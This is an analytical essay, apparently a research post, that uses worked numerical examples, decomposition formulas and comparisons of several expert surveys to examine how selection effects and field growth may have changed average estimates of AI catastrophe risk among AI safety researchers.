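Suppose that 10,000 people could plausibly move into AI safety, and that 70% of them put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, 25% put it at 20% and 5% put it at 60%. Their mean estimate is 0.70 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 11.5%. Their median, or middle estimate, is 5%.

In the early years, worried people are much more likely to join the field. Among people who put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, 1% join. The rate rises to 5% among those who put the risk at 20%, and to 20% among those who put it at 60%. The resulting field has 295 people, with a mean estimate of 30% and a median of 20%. People who put the risk at 60% make up a twentieth of the source population but about a third of the field.

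Then the filter disappears, and 5% of each group joins regardless of belief. By then, new students and researchers have replaced those who left the source population, so its mix of views is the same as before. Nobody leaves the field or revises an estimate.

| Estimate | Source population | Early entry rate | Early members | Later entry rate | Newcomers | Field afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
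| 5% | 7,000 | 1% | 70 | 5% | 350 | 420 |
| 20% | 2,500 | 5% | 125 | 5% | 125 | 250 |
| 60% | 500 | 20% | 100 | 5% | 25 | 125 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2.95% | 295 | 5% | 500 | 795 |

The field has grown to 2.7 times its original size, about the same growth as in McAleese's headcounts. Its mean estimate is now (420 × 5 + 250 × 20 + 125 × 60) ÷ 795, or about 18%, and its median has dropped to 5%. The share of members who estimate the risk at 60% has fallen from 34% to 16%, but their number has risen from 100 to 125.

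The newcomers in this example are exactly as worried as the population they came from. The mean still falls by 12 points because the early members were unusually worried. People usually attribute such a fall to careerists joining the field, but it can happen even if the newcomers are no different from their old colleagues.

The median is less stable than it looks. If 380 newcomers joined instead of 500, slightly under half the field would put the risk at 5%, and the median would still be 20%, although the mean would already have fallen to just under 20%. Real survey answers also cluster on round numbers, so the median can stay the same for years and then jump.

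### How realistic the numbers are

The early field in the example resembles the respondents to *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey of safety researchers whose answers can be reweighted in much the same way. The closest real figures for the source population come from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the answers of 1,321 of those researchers with answers from chatbots. The researchers' median was 5%, as in the example, but their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0 to 70%. Real researchers are therefore more divided than the invented ones, and a larger minority is very worried. If the 500 newcomers had a mean of 16.2%, the field's mean would fall to about 21% instead of 18%.

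Worried people might have been keener to answer the 2023 survey, which would make the source population look more worried than it is. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, argues in its *FAQ* that this can't explain the median, because respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is less reassuring about the mean, which a fairly small number of very worried respondents could raise.

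A twentyfold difference in entry rates may be less extreme than it sounds, because people select themselves strongly even when taking part requires little of them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, about three times the figure for AI researchers. Some of that gap comes from slightly different question wording, a different population and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Still, attending an event is a far smaller commitment than joining the field was before 2022.

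### Changing one assumption at a time

The source population may have become more worried since the early members joined. Suppose it is now split 50/35/15 instead of 70/25/5, which raises its mean from 11.5% to 18.5%. Without a filter, the 500 newcomers consist of 250 people at 5%, 175 at 20% and 75 at 60%, and the field's mean falls to about 23%. So the field's mean can drop by seven points even if the veterans' estimates stay the same and the source population becomes more worried. The number of members at 60% rises by three quarters, to 175, but the median stays at 20%, so a survey that published only its median would show no change.

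There are signs that this has happened, although none is a probability estimate. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond human understanding or control. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could easily agree with both the warning and the call to slow or stop development.

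The population could have become more worried even though AI Impacts found the same median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes in 2023 as in 2016, because the median doesn't depend on how high the estimates above it are. If 51% of the invented population had stayed at 5% while many of the rest moved to 60%, its median would still be 5%.

The filter could also reverse, so that the most worried people become the least likely to join. Someone who puts the risk at 60% might refuse to work for a company that builds AI, and an employer might prefer candidates who seem less likely to resign in protest. If the original source population is unchanged, nobody at 60% joins, and the 25 places they would have taken go to people at 5%, the field's mean falls further, to about 17%, and the number of people at 60% stays at 100. The extra fall is small because dropping the old filter has already removed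 most of the pessimists from the intake.

| | Early field | No filter | No filter, more worried population | Nobody at 60% joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 295 | 795 | 795 | 795 |
| Mean | 30% | 18% | 23% | 17% |
| Median | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Share at 60% | 34% | 16% | 22% | 13% |
| Number at 60% | 100 | 125 | 175 | 100 |

A preference for moderates doesn't always lower the mean, because it can also keep out people with low estimates. If half the newcomers put the risk at 5% and half at 20%, with nobody at 60%, their mean would be 12.5%, slightly higher than with no filter.

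The filter more likely weakened than vanished. MATS still favours applicants who rank the risks from AI much as it does, and other employers rely on recommendations from people already in the field. If the original 70/25/5 population now entered at rates of 1:2:4, the 500 newcomers would include about 250 people who put the risk at 5%, 179 at 20% and 71 at 60%. This is almost exactly the intake from a more worried population with no filter. Researchers could hardly distinguish these two histories even with a perfect survey of the field, but they could by surveying the source population, because people outside the field have become more worried in only one of them.

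### Separating newcomers from changed minds

So far the veterans' estimates have stayed fixed. When they move too, a short formula separates their contribution from the newcomers'. For a field that nobody leaves,

change in mean = s(N − O₁) + (O₁ − O₀)

Here s is the newcomers' share of the enlarged field, and N is their mean estimate. O₀ is the older cohort's mean before the newcomers arrived, and O₁ is the same people's mean afterwards.

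The first term, s(N − O₁), is the composition effect. It is the gap between newcomers and veterans multiplied by the newcomers' share, so a large gap has little effect if few people have joined. The second term, O₁ − O₀, is the within-person change among veterans, which is how much the field's mean would have changed if nobody had joined. In the original example, s is 500 ÷ 795, or 0.63, N is 11.5%, and the veterans stay at 30%. The composition effect is 0.63 × (11.5 − 30), a fall of 11.6 points, and the within-person change is zero.

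Suppose instead that what the veterans see at work raises their mean estimate to 40%. The within-person change is plus 10 points, but the composition effect grows to minus 17.9 points because the newcomers' estimates are further below the veterans'. The field's mean still falls, to about 22%.

Economists developed this formula for a similar problem. An industry's productivity can rise because existing firms improve or because better firms enter, and Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, measured each contribution. They compare entrants with surviving firms at the end of the period, which is why the first term contains O₁ and not O₀. If everyone in the safety field, new and old, now said 40%, the newcomers' contribution should be zero. Comparing them with the veterans' old mean of 30% would credit them with a rise of 6.3 points.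 In Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, the biases that Melitz and Polanec attribute to older methods were as large as 10 percentage points of productivity growth.

The choice of comparison also changes the breakdown when the veterans have moved to 40% and the newcomers have not. If the newcomers are compared with the veterans' old mean, they account for minus 11.6 points and the veterans' revisions for plus 3.7. The total is still a fall of 7.9 points, but the parts are very different. Kitagawa, a sociologist who published an influential method in 1955, averaged the two comparisons to avoid favouring either. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, point out that her method needs only each group's share and rate, not individual answers. That would suit published surveys, which often give little more. But each group has to exist at both dates, so the method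 works better for professions than for entry cohorts, because the later cohort had no members to survey before 2022.

People also leave fields, and the full formula has a third term for departures. If 50 of the early members who put the risk at 60% had given up and left, the mean among those who remained would have dropped from 30% to about 24% before any newcomer arrived. After the original 500 newcomers joined, 75 people would hold the 60% estimate, fewer than at the start, although nobody had become more optimistic.

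Departures had a large effect on American wage statistics in 2020. Crust, Daly and Hobijn (2020), in a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco Economic Letter, found that median weekly pay for full-time workers rose 10.4% in the year to that spring, as employment collapsed. Employers had mostly laid off low-paid workers, who then dropped out of the figures. Pay growth among people who had kept their jobs was almost 8 percentage points lower, and had slowed since the end of 2019 while the published growth rate had risen.

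The formula also uses newcomers' answers at the time of the survey. If safety work has made them more worried since they joined, the formula will understate how much less worried they were at the start.

Sociologists have studied how much public opinion shifts because people change their minds and how much because younger generations replace older ones. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, note that most opinion change in the United States seems to come from replacement, with attitudes to homosexuality a notable exception. In surveys from eight countries, they found that adults changed their minds more on subjects that were easier to discuss. Safety researchers discuss AI risk constantly, so their estimates may be less settled than most political opinions, and it would be unwise to assume that veterans changing their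 minds contributed nothing to the shift in the field's estimates.

### Which statistics reveal the change

The mean is the statistic people quote most, but it can't distinguish a change in the field's membership from a change in members' views. In the original example, it fell from 30% to 18% because 500 people joined. It would have fallen just as far if nobody had joined and every member had cut their estimate by 39%. The two fields would be quite different in other respects, including the standard deviation, which measures how widely the estimates spread around the mean.

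| | Early field | 500 newcomers join | Every member revises down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 18% | 18% |
| Median | 20% | 5% | 12% |
| Standard deviation | 22 points | 19 points | 14 points |
| Share above 50% | 34% | 16% | 0% |
| Number above 50% | 100 | 125 | 0 |

When newcomers bring down the mean, the veterans' high estimates remain. The median falls by a much larger proportion than the mean, the estimates stay widely spread, and a substantial minority is still above 50%. If everyone revises downwards instead, the whole distribution shrinks towards zero and the high estimates disappear. The range is much less informative, because a single pessimist is enough to keep it unchanged. It ran from 5% to 60% before the newcomers joined and still does.

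People don't all revise in proportion, though, and a less even revision could produce every percentage in the newcomers' column. If 54 members at 60% and 32 members at 20% had all switched to 5%, the original 295 people would have the same mean, median, standard deviation and share above 50% as the field of 795, but 46 pessimists instead of 125. Researchers would have to estimate the number of pessimists in the real field by multiplying a survey's percentage by a headcount. The real headcounts are too rough to detect a rise of a quarter in that number, but they might be good enough to show that it had halved.

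## What safety researchers estimated before the expansion

Two surveys asked safety researchers for their risk estimates shortly before ChatGPT came out. They took place nine months apart and reached several of the same organisations, but one has a mean of 23% and a median of 10%, while the other has a mean of about 40% and a median of 30%. Whether the field's average has fallen since then depends on which survey is used as the starting point. For example, a February 2026 survey of the field's leaders had a mean of 34%, which is above 23% but below 40%.

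### Earlier figures from neighbouring groups

Older estimates come mostly from people outside the safety field. In 2008, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed people at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median in AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers was also 5%, but for an extremely bad outcome at any date.

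From 2012 to 2014, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed people with varying claims to AI expertise. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, respondents in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. Both figures may be too high, because people who thought the subject was silly had little reason to reply.

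If people who worry more about AI are more likely to enter the field, that would produce a gap like the one between 20% and 7%. The 2008 figure is harder to explain this way. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophes are presumably more worried than most, yet half of them put the risk from AI at 5% or less. They were asked only about extinction this century, so they may have thought the total risk was higher.

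### The argument behind the 2021 survey

In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the case for catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities together. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The most optimistic inputs he tried gave 0.1%, and the most pessimistic gave 40%.

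Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that 5% was far too optimistic. He quoted a prediction he had made in September 2017 about safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. He expected at least 80% of them to see a greater than 10% chance that failure to solve some technical safety problem would permanently destroy much of the future's value. He also complained that 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe catastrophe at between 1% and 10% in 2017, which excluded what he took to be the majority view of specialists.

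Rohin Shah offered to bet against the prediction and suspected it had been wrong in 2017 too. Carlsmith said it did not match what he had heard from safety researchers outside MIRI. Bensinger then ran a survey to test the prediction.

### Bensinger's survey

Bensinger sent his survey to about 117 people in May 2021, and 44 answered. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy to pass the survey to everyone there who researched long-term AI topics. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer.

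*Existential risk from AI survey results* reports answers to two questions about how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". One asked about this happening because of too little technical safety research. To answer it, respondents had to imagine a civilisation that made an enormous effort, such as having ten thousand top researchers work on safety for 200 years, and judge how much better its future would be. Their mean estimate of the probability was about 30%, and the median was 20%.

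In the other question, the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. This is the question usually quoted. The mean answer was about 40% and the median was 30%. Answers ranged from 2% to 96%, and MIRI's staff were far more pessimistic than the other respondents.

| Respondents to the misaligned-AI question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 80% | 70% |
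| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All named organisations except MIRI (22 people) | 27.8% | 26% |
| No organisation named | 44.6% | 35% |
| Everyone | 40% | 30% |

Many respondents said their numbers were unstable or would change if they thought for longer. One put the risk from misaligned AI at 50%, but added that the answer might be 15% on the most plausible narrow reading of the question. Another answered 56% but would have said 38% if they had taken the wording literally. Shah (2021) covered the survey in an issue of his newsletter, *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, and called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust". He told readers not to cite the survey as showing that experts predict a 30% chance of doom.

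### The survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett

The survey with the lower estimates took place first, in August 2020, but its results came out a few days after Bensinger's. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021) invited 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 responded. They included four of the organisations Bensinger surveyed (MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy) but not OpenAI or DeepMind. They also added many smaller or less specialised organisations, including two university centres that study catastrophic risk and technology policy, and Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal.

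The survey's organisers mainly wanted to know which kinds of catastrophe researchers found most likely, and their published summary did not include an overall probability. In the discussion of Bensinger's results, one organiser reported that respondents' overall estimates had a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. For the next 50 years alone, the mean was 12% and the median 5%. Respondents also estimated the risk if people associated with effective altruism and related movements did no further work on AI safety. The mean then rose to 32% and the median to 25%, so many respondents thought their own community was preventing much of the risk.

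Individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to an Astral Codex Ten post that drew on the unpublished paper. The post described it as notable that even people in this field mostly gave a "low" probability of around 10%. Respondents were also unsure of their answers about the different kinds of catastrophe. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

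### Why similar groups gave such different answers

The gap is more puzzling because the surveys covered different causes. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes wars made worse by AI and deliberate misuse, neither of which fits Bensinger's misaligned-AI question well. One reader noticed that it even includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented had it been built in time. The organisers confirmed that they meant to include such cases, but admitted that respondents might not have realised this. A definition this broad should have produced higher estimates than Bensinger's.

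The wording of the outcome could have had the opposite effect. The two surveys' phrases meant roughly the same thing, but a future worth "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", which some people may have read as extinction. Bensinger would have counted the permanent loss of a tenth of humanity's potential, whereas stricter definitions require the loss of most of it. His survey gave no threshold, so respondents could include futures that are pleasant but fall well short of what was possible.

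The answer formats differed too. Bensinger let people write any probability, while the 2020 survey gave them a list of 33 options starting at 0.0001%. The middle option was 20%, 14 options were below 10%, and only two were above 90%. The organisers used a list because they thought people reason poorly about very small probabilities, but Bensinger pointed out that so many small numbers could suggest that a small answer is normal. Nobody tested how much the format mattered by giving the same people both versions.

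Who was asking may also have influenced respondents' answers. Bensinger's colleagues at MIRI were known for their pessimism, and he had just argued publicly that most specialists put the risk above 10%. *Existential risk from AI survey results* acknowledges that this argument might have anchored people who followed it, or made them reluctant to give him a low number. Other respondents may have understated their estimates to avoid making the community look strange. One person who took the 2020 survey later recalled feeling uneasy for this reason about answering 65% to questions on which respected colleagues would probably say 10%, but gave their real estimate anyway.

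Selective response is another possibility, since only 38% of the people Bensinger invited replied, compared with 56% in 2020. He checked whether his colleagues at MIRI had been especially keen to reply. They made up 15% of the people he invited (17 of 117) and 19% of the respondents who named an organisation (5 of 27), a small difference. But the most worried people within each organisation might still have been the most willing to answer.

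### How much of the gap MIRI explains

MIRI's share of respondents was much larger in Bensinger's survey than in the other one, where only one of the 43 people who named an organisation worked there. A simple reweighting shows how much this matters. Among Bensinger's 27 respondents with a named organisation, the mean for misaligned AI was

(5 × 80 + 22 × 27.8) ÷ 27 = 37.5%

If MIRI's share had been the same as in the 2020 survey, the mean would have been

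(1 × 80 + 42 × 27.8) ÷ 43 = 29%

The reweighting removes 8.5 points, or a little under 60%, of the 14.5-point gap between 37.5% and the 2020 survey's 23%. Those 8.5 points come from differences in who responded to two surveys of much the same field. If a handful of respondents from one organisation can move the mean by that much, a later fall of eight or nine points could come entirely from whom the surveyors reached.

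The calculation leaves out respondents who did not name an organisation, some of whom may have worked at MIRI. This group's mean of 44.6% would be expected if about a third of them worked at MIRI and the rest answered like everyone else. In that case, MIRI staff would account for about 11 of the 17 points between the two surveys' full means, or roughly 65%. But some of the group could equally have been former OpenAI staff, whom Bensinger had invited separately and who may have had no organisation to name.

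MIRI staff account for much less of the difference in medians. Without them, the median among Bensinger's respondents from named organisations was still 26%, compared with 10% in the other survey, so something else must have separated the typical respondents to the two surveys.

The other organisations don't obviously explain the gap. The 2020 survey didn't include OpenAI, whose respondents in Bensinger's survey had a mean of 21%, lower than the 27.8% for all organisations outside MIRI. Removing them from Bensinger's sample would therefore raise its mean and widen the gap. Respondents from organisations found only in the 2020 survey may have been even less worried, particularly at those whose main subject was not advanced AI, but the organisers never published a breakdown that would show this.

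The comparison also overstates MIRI's role, because the 2020 figure includes war and misuse. The median respondent to that survey attributed half of the total risk to three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control or gradually erodes human influence. Halving 23% gives about 11.5% for those scenarios, a very rough figure because it combines a mean with a median. Bensinger's 37.5% would then be 26 points higher, and MIRI's larger share would explain only a third of the difference. The rest would have to come from the wording, the list of answers, the other organisations, Bensinger's reputation or chance, and the published figures aren't enough to show how much each contributed.

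### Was the filter weakening before ChatGPT?

Bensinger had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at the five organisations to give a probability above 10% to the claim about too little research. Of the 19 technical or strategic researchers who responded from those organisations, 11 (58%) did. Bensinger attributed the gap partly to changes in the field since 2017, but he also took it as a reason to doubt that he had been right in the first place.

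The failure is less decisive than it looks. If the true share were 80% and these 19 people were a random sample, a result this low would occur about 2% of the time. But 10 of the 15 technical researchers were above the threshold, and a result that low would occur about 16% of the time. At least two of the other five had answered exactly 10%. If Bensinger had predicted "at least 10%" instead of "more than 10%", at least 12 of the 15 would have met the threshold, reaching the 80% he expected.

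The other four researchers worked only on strategy or governance, and just one of them was above the threshold. Four people are too few to show how governance researchers differed from technical ones. But the field has since grown most in non-technical work, and if those newcomers resemble these four, the average could have fallen even if the kind of person joining each branch stayed the same.

A real change between 2017 and 2021 would mean that the entry filter had begun to weaken well before ChatGPT. One possible cause is that MIRI's share of the field shrank as other organisations hired, which would have lowered the average estimate even if no careerists or machine-learning professors had joined. If the field were half MIRI staff and half other researchers, and both groups held the estimates they gave in 2021, the mean estimate of the risk from misaligned AI would be about 54%. If MIRI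 staff made up 15% of the field, as they did of the people Bensinger invited, the mean would be about 35%. But no survey from 2017 shows what people at the five organisations believed then, and Bensinger had based his prediction on private correspondence and a discussion with one researcher outside MIRI.

It is at least as likely that the filter was never as strong as Bensinger assumed. Shah doubted the prediction for 2017 as well as for 2021, and Carlsmith's conversations with researchers gave him a similar impression. Both had good reason to know, though they were also defending lower estimates than Bensinger's. The 2008 conference is also weak evidence for a weaker filter, because it shows that people could take a serious interest in catastrophic AI when hardly anyone did and still put the risk at around 5%.

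Many early members had also revised their views before the newcomers arrived. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the scenario made famous by Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* since their first year in the field. In that scenario, a single hostile system rapidly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett caution that respondents' total estimates may not have fallen, because they might simply have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first.

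Some of that revision could come from selection in who joined the field. In the discussion of Carlsmith's report, Max Daniel raised the possibility that people joined partly because they had overestimated the risk by chance. If so, many of them should lower their estimates as they learn more, even if the danger stays the same. Daniel also thought they might instead have been quicker than others to notice warning signs, in which case their estimates would have no particular reason to fall.

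How much of the first premise holds depends on what counts as a high estimate. At least half of the respondents in 2020 put the risk at 10% or less, so people who expected disaster were never a majority of the field. But 10% is twice the median that machine-learning researchers gave in 2016. Carlsmith was investigating the risk for a living when he put it at 5% by 2070, so a lower estimate did not keep everyone out of the field. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* records that he had raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later.

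## What machine-learning academics and lab staff estimate

Machine-learning academics estimate a lower risk of catastrophe than safety researchers do, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. In October 2023 the academics' median estimate was 5% or 10%, and their mean ranged from 9% to 19%. The fourth premise concerns a smaller group, the academics who have moved into safety, and they could easily be more worried than those who have not. There are hardly any figures for lab staff.

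### One population, four questions

The main evidence on academics comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley that first surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey, which went to about 18,500 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences or in one journal. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each, and 2,778 took part. Nearly all answered a general question about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

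| Question | Answers | Mean | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

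These answers are inconsistent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet respondents asked about control gave a mean three points higher than those asked the first question, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Naming a cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine. The general question produced the lowest mean, though it should have produced the highest because it covers terrible outcomes besides extinction and assumes that the machines exist. The mean was probably low because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, three of which were neutral or good.

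The wording therefore affects any comparison with safety researchers. The question about control is closest to the one about misaligned AI in Bensinger's 2021 survey, where the mean answer was about 40% and the median 30%. The academics' mean is about half as high, and their median is a third as high. The first question is closer to the one Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked in 2020, where the mean answer was 23% and the median 10%. The academics' mean on the first question is only seven points lower.

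AI Impacts had asked three of the four questions in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and comparing the results shows that the source population didn't become more worried, at least at first. The mean estimate went from 15.7% to 16.2% on the first question, from 20.5% to 19.4% on the question about control, and from 14% to 9% on the general one. Worry didn't rise even though, over the same 14 months, the date by which respondents collectively gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

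AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in June 2026 its methodology page still listed the results as "coming soon". In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked the Effective Altruism Forum for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. The best estimates from academics are therefore three years old, and AI has improved greatly since then.

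Academics' estimates vary with where they studied and, slightly, with how long they have worked in their field. In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report a median extinction estimate of 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia, against 5% for Europe and North America. Newcomers who studied in Asia may therefore come from a more worried population. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field. Fellowships and doctoral programmes recruit mostly people early in their careers.

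### Who answered, and what they meant by 5%

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached took the survey reported in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024). When Grace presented the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

AI Impacts replies that few people could have known what the survey would ask. The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. If the extinction questions had put researchers off, many should have stopped there. The team also looked up samples of people who had and hadn't responded. Researchers at companies were only 61% as common among respondents, but the median extinction estimate was 5% in both companies and universities, so correcting the imbalance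 wouldn't change the median. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who turned down the survey to give their reasons. Twelve did, and two of them gave reasons related to their opinions, such as a worry that long-term risks draw attention away from present ones.

This defends the median better than the mean, and AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers were probably keener than others to take part.

Another objection is that people who write 5% may mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave extinction estimates almost a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts answers that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. It adds that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave slightly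 higher estimates. If the original figures were careless, these researchers should have given much lower ones.

### What academics worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities. They think such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide how varied and uncertain their opinions are. In June and July 2024, their team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers, less than malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%).

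The 3.4% excludes some answers that many safety researchers would include. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. One answer under disempowerment described people losing power as AI systems became more capable, an outcome that AI Impacts' extinction questions would cover. The three categories together come to at most 8.4%, still a small minority.

However, a researcher's main worry is a poor guide to their p(doom). Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts' respondents seem to have felt this way. Asked about 11 possible problems over the next 30 years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem. In the full sample, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The UCL result is better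 evidence of what academics would choose to work on. A definition of the field limited to severe risks may exclude a professor whose first safety project is about misinformation.

AI Impacts thinks its own methods are better than UCL's, and it has a point about response rates. The UCL team reports a rate of 7.6%, but that counts every survey someone started. The 4,260 people in its analysis were about 4% of the 99,516 it invited. UCL didn't pay respondents, and AI Impacts found no report that it had tried to measure how they differed from those who didn't respond. UCL reached a wider group, including scientists who apply AI in other disciplines. Few of those scientists are likely to join the AI safety field, so the conference authors AI Impacts surveyed are a more useful sample for the fourth premise.

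### Tools and agents

The third survey is much smaller and helps explain why the professions disagree. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. The study reports how far they agreed with nine statements and, despite its title, gives no p(doom) for any group. Several statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

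| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
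| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators will be able to switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and want more caution. Safety researchers were more likely to be in the second group.

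The division is less sharp than the labels suggest. Across the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, and roughly what one would expect from someone with a p(doom) of 5%.

The safety column also covers very few people. Its averages are all consistent with seven respondents, and the industry averages are consistent with 14. With groups this small, the gap between academics and industry could easily be due to chance, but the gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger.

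Field also measured how well people knew the safety literature, including the term instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. In the detailed results, 21% knew the term fairly well or better, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The study's abstract instead describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it.

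### Lab staff

Nobody seems to have published risk estimates from a leading AI company that separate its safety staff from its other employees. The surveys' industry category would include both an engineer at OpenAI and someone who builds fraud detection for a bank. Industry respondents gave answers similar to those of academics. AI Impacts found the same median for both groups, and in Field's survey, people in industry were only slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated. At UCL, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at firms were more likely than those elsewhere to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Their knowledge of the technology or their financial interest in it could explain this difference.

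Public accounts suggest a wide range of views inside the leading companies. Aaronson gave his 2% while working on safety at OpenAI, but some researchers Sun interviewed thought the systems they were building might kill everyone. OpenAI's respondents to the 2021 survey gave a mean estimate of 21% for misaligned AI, but the survey was meant for staff who worked on long-term questions, so it is little evidence of what the company's other employees thought.

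The missing figures matter most for engineers whom companies transfer into safety roles, because they passed through almost no entry filter. If they resemble other people in industry, their median estimate would be about 5%, and they would fit the fourth premise better than any other newcomers. Staff who joined a lab from a safety organisation may well be as worried as the veterans they used to work with.

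### Who leaves machine learning for safety

The fourth premise is about the people who joined the field, but the surveys covered people who could join it. If newcomers were a random sample of conference authors, their mean would be 16.2%. They make up about 64% of the field by McAleese's headcounts. If the veterans kept the 23% that safety researchers gave in 2020, the newcomers would lower the field's mean by 0.64 × (23 − 16.2), or about 4 points. With Bensinger's 40% in place of the 23%, and the 19.4% from the question about control in place of the 16.2%, the fall would be about 13 points.

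But people who change careers to work on a danger are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose that a researcher's chance of moving into safety is proportional to their estimate, so that someone at 40% is twice as likely to move as someone at 20%. This is a milder filter than the one in the invented field, where people at 60% were 20 times as likely to join as people at 5%. Here they would be 12 times as likely. The newcomers' mean depends on the mean and standard deviation of the whole population, which for the first question were 16.2% and 23 points:

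(16.2² + 23²) ÷ 16.2 ≈ 49%

That is higher than the mean in either survey of safety researchers. It is so high because academics disagree widely, and the filter selects from the many who are very worried.

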